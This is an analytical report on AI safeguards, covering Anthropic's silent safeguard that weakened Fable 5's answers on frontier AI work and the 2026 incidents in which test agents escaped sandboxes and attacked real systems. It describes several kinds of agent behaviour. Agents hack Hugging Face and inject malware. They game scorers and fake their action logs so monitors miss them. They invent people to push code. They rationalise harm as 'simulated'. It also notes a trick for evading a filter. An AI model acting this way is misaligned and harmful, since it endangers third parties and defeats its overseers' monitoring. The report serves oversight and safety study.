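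The wish to launch sooner is a better explanation, but speed by itself didn't require silence. Anthropic also lacked a precise filter for biology, and it launched with a crude one that notified users when it was triggered. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked on launch day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why there was no classifier to downgrade AI research requests in the same way. Anthropic announced one the next day. Silence let the company launch quickly without interrupting many of the programmers who use Claude for ordinary AI work, which benefited both those programmers and Anthropic's sales.

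Anthropic's wording suggests a competitive motive. In the system card's section on model welfare, Anthropic calls these measures "competitive use safeguards". spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a summary of the company's documentation, describes the category that replaced the silent safeguard as "competing-model development", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. These labels may simply follow the contract that the safeguard enforces, but a team concerned only with danger would have had little reason to choose them.

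The explanation about foreign adversaries deserves less weight than the original one because Anthropic offered it only after the criticism began, and Section 1.5 didn't mention it. It has some basis, since chip design was one of the three examples from the start. But it fits the other two poorly, because a training pipeline is just as useful to an American startup as to a Chinese chipmaker.

The facts suggest that Anthropic kept the restriction quiet mainly to launch quickly with few complaints, but they don't show why it wanted the restriction. Safety and competition are both plausible reasons, and Anthropic has cited both the danger and its ban on competing models. Mowshowitz suspected a mixture and thought either reason was legitimate. That is fair, but customers still need to know that a commercial interest may affect how broad the company makes the restriction.

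### The argument for silence and the replies

The security argument for silence is serious. If a filter announces every block, someone seeking blocked help can reword the request, see whether the notice appears, keep the wordings that come closest to passing, and repeat. Software can do this thousands of times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking that improves prompts based on whether a classifier flags them. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, this method can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers.

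An attacker learns much less from each attempt when a safeguard is silent. If the full model solved a certain task 80% of the time and the weakened model 60%, an attacker would need roughly 80 tries with each to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards. With a visible notice, the attacker would know after one try which model had responded.

Harmless users can benefit from this too. A developer that expects people to probe a filter has to make it broad enough to catch reworded requests, so it also catches more innocent ones. Mowshowitz quoted a user who claimed to get help with interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, by writing "for safety reasons" every six words and never using the word "improve". Mowshowitz took most such posts as jokes or guesses, but people with worse intentions can try the same trick.

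It is uncertain how long the secrecy would have lasted. A reader of the essay argued that China would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat weak answers as refusals. Another replied that someone who had never seen the full model do AI research would struggle to recognize the weakened version. A capable state probably could have worked out the pattern, but the delay would have had some value.

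Those benefits have to be weighed against the harm silence does to people whom Anthropic did not want to restrict. Users can't report a false positive they can't see. According to the essay, past complaints made Anthropic's classifiers more precise, and a silent safeguard removes both the complaints and much of the pressure to respond to them. After the change, one reader reported a fallback to Opus 4.8 while checking suspicious mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answer was so good that the reader would not have detected the switch without the notice. The weaker answer did little harm, but under the original design nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the mistake.

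Silently weakening a model can also make research results unreliable. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect told WIRED that the policy could have hindered the outside firms that test frontier models. A firm that tested Fable 5 on building a training pipeline might have measured the weakened model and published the score as Fable 5's own. The score would then have understated AI's ability to speed up AI research, which is the danger Anthropic said it was worried about. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, many safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard.

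Deliberately weakened answers could also have hidden a more dangerous fault. In the system card, Anthropic considers the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. One of its reassurances, which it rates as weak, is that the people running the model would probably notice "clumsy or inexplicable actions". But with a silent safeguard in place, someone who noticed a strange error in a training pipeline could not have told whether Anthropic's policy, an ordinary mistake or a misbehaving model had caused it.

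A developer can widen the scope of a silent safeguard without outsiders noticing. If Anthropic had extended its safeguard from frontier training to smaller models, users might have found Fable 5 somewhat worse at the work, but they could not have told whether the cause was a new restriction or an ordinary decline in quality. Goldman reports that developers had already complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it perform worse.

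A hidden safeguard that weakens very few answers can also damage trust among many users. Mowshowitz compared the 0.03% of requests whose answers Anthropic meant to weaken with a hypothetical 3% whose senders worry that theirs were weakened. The 3% is a guess, but at those rates a million requests would produce 300 weakened answers and 30,000 answers that users suspect were weakened. A visible safeguard that fired ten times as often would send 3,000 of those requests to Opus 4.8, but everyone else would know that they had the full model.

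Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company already limits its models in ways users can't see, since training discourages some kinds of answers. This weakens the claim that undisclosed limits were entirely new. But limits from training are part of the model that everyone uses, so researchers measure them when they test it. Anthropic's safeguard changed the model only for certain requests, and researchers would not have known which ones.

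### Why the cyber and biology safeguards were visible

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that if silence makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic had more reason to use it against hackers and people trying to make biological weapons. For example, when asked to find flaws in a computer system, Fable 5 could have pretended to try and returned only trivial ones, and an attacker would have struggled to tell whether it was holding back.

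There is a good reason to use a visible fallback for questions about security and toxins, though Anthropic did not give it in its June statements. In these fields, a bad answer can be more dangerous than no answer. A deliberately poor answer would leave a defender believing that a vulnerable system was safe, and a doctor might act on a poor answer about a toxin. A visible fallback protects people from this, even if it helps attackers probe the filter. Bad advice about a training pipeline mostly wastes time and money.

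Anthropic's explanation also accounts for part of the difference. It had been running classifiers against biological weapons since May 2025 and had tested the cyber safeguards with outside attackers before the launch. If its filter for AI development was less mature, letting people probe it would have been riskier. But in that case, the choice depended on how ready each filter was, not on a principle that the most dangerous requests call for the most secrecy. Anyone who defends silence as a security measure has to explain why Anthropic did not use it in areas where a successful attack could kill people.

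### How much credit the disclosure deserves

Anthropic disclosed the policy in its system card even though it was embarrassing. The company could have weakened the answers without telling anyone, and outsiders would have had great difficulty proving it. Because a company gains little from volunteering a fact like this, the disclosure is better evidence of honesty than a general promise of openness. That evidence is limited, however, because many employees presumably knew about the safeguard, and a leak would have done far more damage than the disclosure.

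Critics' complaint that the passage was buried is only partly fair. The system card is 319 pages long, but Section 1.5 is in the introduction, where a careful reader would soon find it. Most customers don't read system cards, though, and the places they were more likely to look had less information. The card's executive summary mentions safeguards for areas "such as biology and cybersecurity". In a launch-day interview with Fortune, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged that the model would block some harmless requests, but Goldman notes that Anthropic did not specifically address a possible backlash over the research restrictions.

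Security can't justify leaving the safeguard out of the launch post. The argument about probing is a reason not to tell users when a particular request has triggered a filter, but the system card had already disclosed that this filter exists, and anyone trying to defeat it would read the card. The omission therefore gave no extra protection against skilled attackers and left ordinary customers less informed. Anthropic may have considered 0.03% of traffic too little to mention, but it should have stated the exception alongside its promise to inform users.

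Anthropic handled the correction better. In the changelog, it lists the sections it rewrote and acknowledges that the earlier version worked differently. It also kept an account of the original safeguard's effects on the model. Early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning and apparent distress, though Anthropic found no increase in distress with the version it launched. But the new Section 1.5 omits the original wording, including the 0.03% estimate and the list of techniques. Anyone assessing a launch should save the system card on the first day, because later versions may describe a different safeguard.

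### What the reversal says about motive, and what visibility cost

Anthropic reversed the policy without first defending it in public. Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ and the accompanying explanation a B-. The reversal is good evidence that the company listens to researchers and customers, at least when thousands of them might stop trusting its newest product, but it is weak evidence about why Anthropic built the safeguard. A company concerned about danger and one concerned about competitors would both have wanted to end the outcry.

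The reversal also left the restriction in place. Anthropic now lists "frontier_llm" in its API documentation as a reason for refusal, next to "cyber" and "bio". Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred the company to drop the category. In a note added to the Interconnects article, Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully repair the broken trust. An exemption for independent safety researchers, or a limit on Anthropic's own use of the model for frontier research, would have been better evidence of the company's motive, because a company trying only to stay ahead would have been reluctant to offer either.

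The change showed that the safeguard did not need to be hidden from users. Anthropic was willing to pursue the same purpose with a visible filter once it accepted that more harmless requests would trigger the filter. The original design had avoided interrupting the people who made those requests, but it left everyone who worked on AI unsure whether they were getting the model's best answer.

Anthropic acknowledged to WIRED that a visible safeguard has to flag more requests, but it has not published how many more. The rewritten system card still says that the classifiers "narrowly target" frontier development and should not affect most AI research. Both statements could be true if the safeguard originally flagged very few requests, but readers cannot check because the new Section 1.5 gives no estimate, as the old one did. Anthropic did ask users to report mistakes through a feedback command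 in Claude Code, a thumbs-down in its apps or an appeal form for API requests. Because users now see a notice, they know when there is something to report, and researchers can count how often the notices appear in harmless work.

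## Checking internal use and testing, where safeguards are often off

Users of Fable 5 now see a notice when a filter is triggered, but outsiders get no notice when a company's staff run a model with the filters off. Developers and outside testers routinely use reduced-safeguard settings, which are tests or internal uses of a model in which somebody has deliberately turned off some of its normal safeguards. Several of the most serious AI accidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened in these settings.

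### Why testers turn filters off

A working filter hides what a model can do, so a developer that tested only the filtered product could find little dangerous ability, conclude that the model needed few safeguards, and remove the filter that had produced the low score. OpenAI's finding that Astra might be Critical and Anthropic's close call on biology both depended on knowing what the models could do without safeguards.

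Some testers do more than remove filters so they can find out the most an attacker could achieve. OpenAI let some models in its hacking tests reason for far longer than its products allow. The UK AI Security Institute gave models access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

These are strong reasons, but they apply only to safeguards that would distort the result. A classifier that blocks cyberattacks would ruin a test of how well a model can carry them out, but a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't change the score unless somebody stops the run. Stopping a model that has left its test environment wouldn't distort the result, because the model is no longer doing the task the testers wanted to measure.

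A model monitored during training may learn to evade whatever the monitor penalizes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company modified a monitor for its training environments to avoid this. The problem doesn't arise in a test whose results never feed back into training. Monitoring also costs money, but a developer that leaves it off to save money should say so rather than claim it was left off to get accurate measurements.

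Anthropic defends testing without the usual safeguards in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but adds that such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anyone who removes a filter is therefore deciding to rely on the remaining containment.

### What was off in OpenAI's July test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network, largely to find ways to cheat on the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

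The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other routes. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack, 93% came from the unsolved 198. Removing impossible tasks would have made the test safer and more accurate, although METR points out that they aren't always easy to identify.

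| Safeguard | Status in the July test | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off | They would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure |
| Product setup, including standing instructions to stay within bounds | Not used | Research models get simpler, generic instructions in tests |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | Not used | It belongs to the products, and OpenAI had not extended it to all internal tests |
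| Chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior | Not running | Earlier monitoring had concentrated on coding work by staff |
| Sandbox, the isolated environment for the test | On | The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a shared service |
| General security monitoring | On | It alerted staff on June 27, July 5 and July 19 |

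In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled." The only reason it gave was that the test was aimed at cyber vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for turning off the classifiers, but a poor one for not reading the agents' reasoning.

According to the fuller account OpenAI published on August 26, its chain-of-thought monitors already covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but did not run on these tests. OpenAI attributed this gap to its focus on coding work and did not suggest that monitoring would have spoiled the results. The gap was especially dangerous because OpenAI had told highly persistent models to hack and had removed the filters that would normally stop them.

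### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published with its August account, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal software service in May, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

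On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on July 4. Responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, removed the agents' access and blocked the routes the agents had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

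OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance in early July. But its own responders had identified the board on June 27, more than a week before the restart.

OpenAI's account does not make clear who had the authority to stop the tests. The on-call staff gave advice on June 27, but OpenAI does not name the person or group that decided to continue, or the one that approved the restart. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

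The July 21 disclosure also made OpenAI's detection sound better than it was. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. The agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered that alert. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that Hugging Face's staff and software had already detected and stopped the intrusion on their side.

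After that alert, OpenAI quickly stopped the tests, connected them with the Hugging Face attack within about a day, and told both Hugging Face and the public. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details. About a month later, OpenAI published its technical report, which included the warnings from May and June that outsiders would have struggled to discover. This disclosure is good evidence that the company was honest about the past, but it also shows that the company had been poor at supervising its own tests.

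### Would the missing safeguards have stopped the attack?

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the software and standing instructions from its products. This suggests that much of the danger came from how OpenAI had set up the models, and that a fairly easy change could have reduced it.

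The figure has several weaknesses. The technical report describes the experiments as preliminary, and "can drop" may refer to the best result rather than the typical one. OpenAI attributes the improvement to ChatGPT's setup in some passages and to the setup of Codex, its coding tool, in another. The result also comes from a simulated choice by one model, while the real attack involved many agents that shared what they found.

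A hundredfold reduction can still leave some attacks when a developer runs a model many thousands of times. METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so a reduction that applied evenly would have left about seven. Seven agents might never have organized themselves, which would have prevented the attack. But a single agent made the first break into Hugging Face's systems and others copied it, so a small number could also have been enough.

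OpenAI's other main claim is that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. Some wrote that their actions were unauthorized and then continued.

However, OpenAI was describing the monitors it had in August, after it had improved them using "the hindsight of our investigation". It had made them better at recognizing the kinds of behavior that occurred in the incident, then tested them on that same incident, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch other kinds of behavior. A fairer test would use attacks that the monitors' designers had not seen and report how many false alarms the monitors raised on ordinary work.

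OpenAI's monitoring that spring did less well. The company was already monitoring many of its largest training runs, but it found only in later reviews that cheating and unauthorized communication had grown during the research model's training. Either the monitors did not cover that training, or they missed the behavior, or nobody acted on what they found.

An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the test. OpenAI received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. The claim about monitoring therefore depends on staff responding differently to alerts, and replaying old transcripts cannot test whether they would.

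### What METR and Redwood Research could confirm

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the incident. Two worked for METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Greenblatt had criticized Anthropic's change to its security rule in 2025. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

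Their report supports much of OpenAI's account. It confirms that the classifiers were intentionally off for GPT-5.6 Sol, that impossible tasks pushed agents toward cheating, and that agents joined the attack although they recognized it was outside their task. The investigators also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

But METR could not check OpenAI's two most reassuring claims, the hundredfold reduction and the earlier alarm, so its work does not confirm them. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI also chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on its network. METR published its findings before seeing OpenAI's report.

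The two reports also differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI emphasized in July that the agents were seeking the test's solutions, but METR found that they seemed to focus more on learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

A more important difference is over whether agents successfully manipulated the records of their actions. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained actions or results that agents had successfully faked, though only in small and obvious trials. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI did not count fakes whose preparation was visible. An assessor should ask which explanation applies, because a monitor may miss what an agent did if the record it reads has been faked.

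METR was unusually frank about the limits of its investigation. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR said the redactions removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The investigators also admitted that they had thought about how their wording might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stood by their conclusions, but their access depended on the company's goodwill.

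### Anthropic's tests and an explanation that changed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had deliberately removed the cyber safeguards. It had also told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

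In the incident that Anthropic later found most worrying, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions before the company contacted them.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. It reasoned that the models had been misinformed and believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgment. It reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers replayed the Mythos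 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Publishing early helped the victims and other developers, and Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its explanation. But the first explanation was also the more comfortable one for a company that sells the model. Outsiders should treat a developer's explanation in the first weeks after an incident as provisional, especially when it blames a faulty setting.

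Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied closely. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the filters on autonomous actions in its coding products would have blocked two. Its new monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

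This result is a useful check on OpenAI's claim about early warning. OpenAI's agents often wrote plainly that they were breaking the rules, which made them easy to catch. A model that first reasons its way to the conclusion that the rules don't apply is harder to catch this way. Including a failure makes Anthropic's evidence more credible, even though the company again ran the tests itself.

### The UK institute's test and who chose each setting

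In late July, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

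UK AISI deliberately allowed access to the open internet in this exercise. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped everything within about an hour.

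Reports of the summer's accidents often group them together, but different parties had made the decisions.

| Test | Who turned the filters off | Why the models could reach the internet | Monitoring at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI | The agents broke out of the sandbox | General security alerts, but no reading of the agents' reasoning |
| Irregular's tests of Claude | Anthropic | A faulty setting that neither company noticed | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward |
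| UK AISI's exercise | UK AISI, using access that developers had given it | UK AISI allowed it | General security alerts |

The table doesn't show who was to blame. A developer that lends out a model without filters is still partly responsible for the conditions in which others use it. OpenAI (2026), whose models were also involved in an incident at Irregular, promised on August 4 to review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible. Government testers need the same scrutiny from outsiders as companies do, since UK AISI made a similar mistake about monitoring even though it has no product to sell.

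In October the institute published a further study of the case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommended that testers treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their finding weakens the common defense that a model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real.

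### When filters blocked the defenders

OpenAI's agents attacked without filters, but the filters on commercial models hindered the people investigating the attack. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

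The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company. Hugging Face recommended that defenders have such a model ready before an emergency, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

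METR's investigators ran into the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack. OpenAI turned off the cyber classifiers for them, a step METR called crucial for its work. Hugging Face had no such arrangement when it needed one, and OpenAI admitted the company to its program for trusted defenders only afterward.

A classifier that sees only the text of a request can't reliably tell investigators from criminals, since both may paste in the same commands. Vetted access solves part of the problem if the vetting happens before an attack. An assessor who asks a developer why a filter was off in a test should also ask how quickly a hospital or small software company under attack could get the same filter lifted.

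### The rules that followed

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym, locked away the research model and, on July 25, ended all training and use of it. It then adopted broader rules for its research:

- It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and reward, and all tests, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers every use with tools.
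- The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- Technical controls bar high-risk work from direct or indirect internet access. Such work may use only a store of saved web content, and only where a task needs it.
- High-risk code must run in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network protection.

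The 30-minute rule is the most important change, because it makes stopping the default. On June 27, staff confirmed that the alert was real but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it. The allowed delay seems reasonable for an attack like July's, in which the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold to broad control of Hugging Face's systems. It would be too long for an attack that took minutes, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

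In August, OpenAI was still developing some of the promised measures, including tools to halt whole categories of tests, a way to end a test if nobody answers an alert, and the detailed list of behaviors that staff must escalate. Outsiders can't see whether the finished rules are working, so they should ask for simple counts, such as how many serious alerts the company received in a quarter and how many led to a pause.

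Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, then resumed them under new conditions. It asked testers to use a sealed sandbox by default, verify it before every test and check that each task is solvable. Testers must also monitor runs live and end any that leave the agreed scope. Anthropic also wants them to tell the model "You should not access the internet", which still applies if a setting is wrong, instead of "You do not have internet access", which would then be false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

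UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, which used to be the default. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute adopts the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is the right standard for testing with reduced safeguards, because the purpose of the test is to find out what the model will do.

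### What the public learns about internal use

Developers publish most of their information about safeguards when they launch a product. If a model is never released, the public may not know it exists. People outside OpenAI learned about its research model because the model attacked somebody. Even then, OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model" and explained a week later that it had never intended to release the model.

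Internal use deserves attention even when it doesn't involve hacking tests. Staff give models access to code and computing systems, often for long tasks, and a short check beforehand may miss problems that appear only with time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The most concerning behavior emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on a single approval at the start and more on gradual rollout, live monitoring and repeated authorization.

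Safeguards can also be off by accident. In August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal coding agents had been more developed than its monitoring of tests. A developer that says it "monitors internal use" may therefore be monitoring most of its work but not the riskiest part.

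Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this secret. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed details from METR's report about how it had trained and used the research model. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript but withheld others to protect the organizations its models had attacked. A precise description of a monitor could help someone evade it, and news of a powerful unreleased model may encourage rivals to speed up or others to try to steal it.

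These reasons are much weaker for basic facts about oversight. A company could publish the share of its tool-using tests that a monitor covers, the longest time a serious alert went unanswered, and the job title of the person who can halt a run. None of this would help a rival build a better model. If even a model's existence is sensitive, the developer can inform a regulator in confidence, as California already requires for summaries of internal risk. The public then has to trust the regulator to read the disclosures and act on them.

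### Questions to ask about a reduced-safeguard setting

1. **What is off?** Ask for each safeguard separately, because "reduced safeguards" can mean one missing filter or no protection at all. Ask how each one would have distorted the result. If the developer has no answer for a particular safeguard, the needs of testing don't explain its absence.
2. **What replaces it?** Find out what would stop the model if the sandbox failed, and whether anyone tested that protection with the model in question. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Ask whether a person or program watches the test live and can end it.
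3. **Who approved it?** Identify who removed the filters, who allowed any internet access and who was responsible for checking the settings. These may be three different organizations. Ask who can stop the test, whether that person would hear about an alert at night, and who must agree before it restarts.
4. **When does it come back on?** A setting meant for one test should end with that test. For a standing exemption, ask for a review date and for the events that would bring the review forward, such as a more capable model or a serious alert. UK AISI's permission for open internet access had been reasonable for weaker models, and it stayed in place until Mythos 5 had used it against real people.

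## Testing the product from outside

Anyone with an account can send requests to a company's public product and record the responses, even though outsiders can't watch its internal tests. If the product displays a notice when a safeguard activates, a patient tester can learn what triggers it, how often it stops harmless work and whether that changes over time. Safeguards that activate without a notice are far harder to study this way.

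### What Fable 5's first testers saw

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 fall back to the weaker Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, or the classifier may have been inconsistent from one try to the next. Asking the question several times on each day would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

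Whether the fallback was a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, so the classifier was arguably working as intended. But the question is harmless, and blocking it does nothing to prevent a biological weapon. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a company can lower its false positive rate just by saying it meant to block more. Testers should therefore decide for themselves what counts as harmless before they start.

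Benchmarking organizations were the first to count fallbacks systematically. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before the launch, with Anthropic's cooperation, and recorded how often the model fell back. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from other testers.

| What the testers or Anthropic counted | Share with a fallback or refusal | Reported by |
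|---|---|---|
| Sessions of ordinary use | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Real-world work tasks (GDPval-AA) | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Tasks in a mixed set of ten benchmarks | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI | Nearly 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

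These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different work and use different units. A session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each equally likely to cause a fallback, a 5% rate per session would mean that about one request in 390 caused a fallback. An average can also hide large differences between tests. In Vals AI's results, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall index score from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

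Comparisons over time have the same problem with units. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens (pieces of text) in its test of Fable 5.1. The June figure was 8% of tasks, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the classifiers had improved.

Some testers had to search Claude Code's logs to find out which model had answered, because it recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, meant to catch misuse, would have exposed its private questions. This left less independent evidence about the product.

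### OpenAI's rerouted security requests

OpenAI introduced a similar fallback with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. When automated monitors detected signs of hacking, they sent the traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for programmers. The company acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security. It expected the change to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure.

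At first, OpenAI showed a notice only in an early test version of its command-line tool. It promised notices in its other products within days, and API customers could check their request logs to see which model had responded. OpenAI had disclosed the rule and the substitute model, but for a short time it did not notify some users when the rule applied to them.

This was still more open than Fable 5's original silent safeguard, because programmers could check the logs and the substitute was a known model rather than a deliberately weakened one. But anyone who compared models in a product that didn't show the notice could have mistaken GPT-5.2's work for GPT-5.3-Codex's.

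OpenAI also applied some of its checks to whole accounts, though it planned to check individual requests in most cases. A tester who sends a batch of borderline security questions may therefore change how the product handles the next harmless question from the same account. Affected users could regain the newer model by verifying their identity.

### A test that needs only an ordinary account

A useful test compares requests that differ only in topic, and repeats them on known dates. The numbers below suit a small team.

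1. **Write the requests first.** Prepare 100 harmless questions in the field that the safeguard covers and match each with a question of similar length and difficulty from an unrelated field. For example, pair a question about a blood test result with one about a car's diagnostic code. Add 100 borderline questions from legitimate professional work, such as how an antivenom works. Ask two people who know the field to sort the questions before anyone sees the results.
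2. **Stay within the rules.** Leave out anything the provider forbids, and don't reword a blocked request to get it through. Rewording would turn a measurement of the safeguard into an attempt to defeat it.
3. **Repeat each request.** Send it five times over several days, in random order and in a new conversation each time. A fresh conversation matters because one fallback can affect later answers in the same thread. Have a colleague send the harmless questions from an account that has never sent the borderline ones.
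4. **Record everything.** Save the date and time, the product, the type of account, the settings, the full answer, any notice and the name of the responding model.
5. **Use a comparison model.** Send the same requests to the named fallback model on the same days. If both products fail at once, the cause may be an outage. If only the newer one stops answering, a safeguard is more likely.
6. **Run the set again.** Do this every month and after every announced change. Keep the questions private so that the developer can't adjust its classifier to them.

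Running each question five times shows whether the classifier is consistent, but it doesn't turn 100 questions into 500 independent ones. If the safeguard flags five of the 100 harmless questions, the true rate for questions of that kind could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With a range that wide, the test can't rank two similar products, but it can detect a large change.

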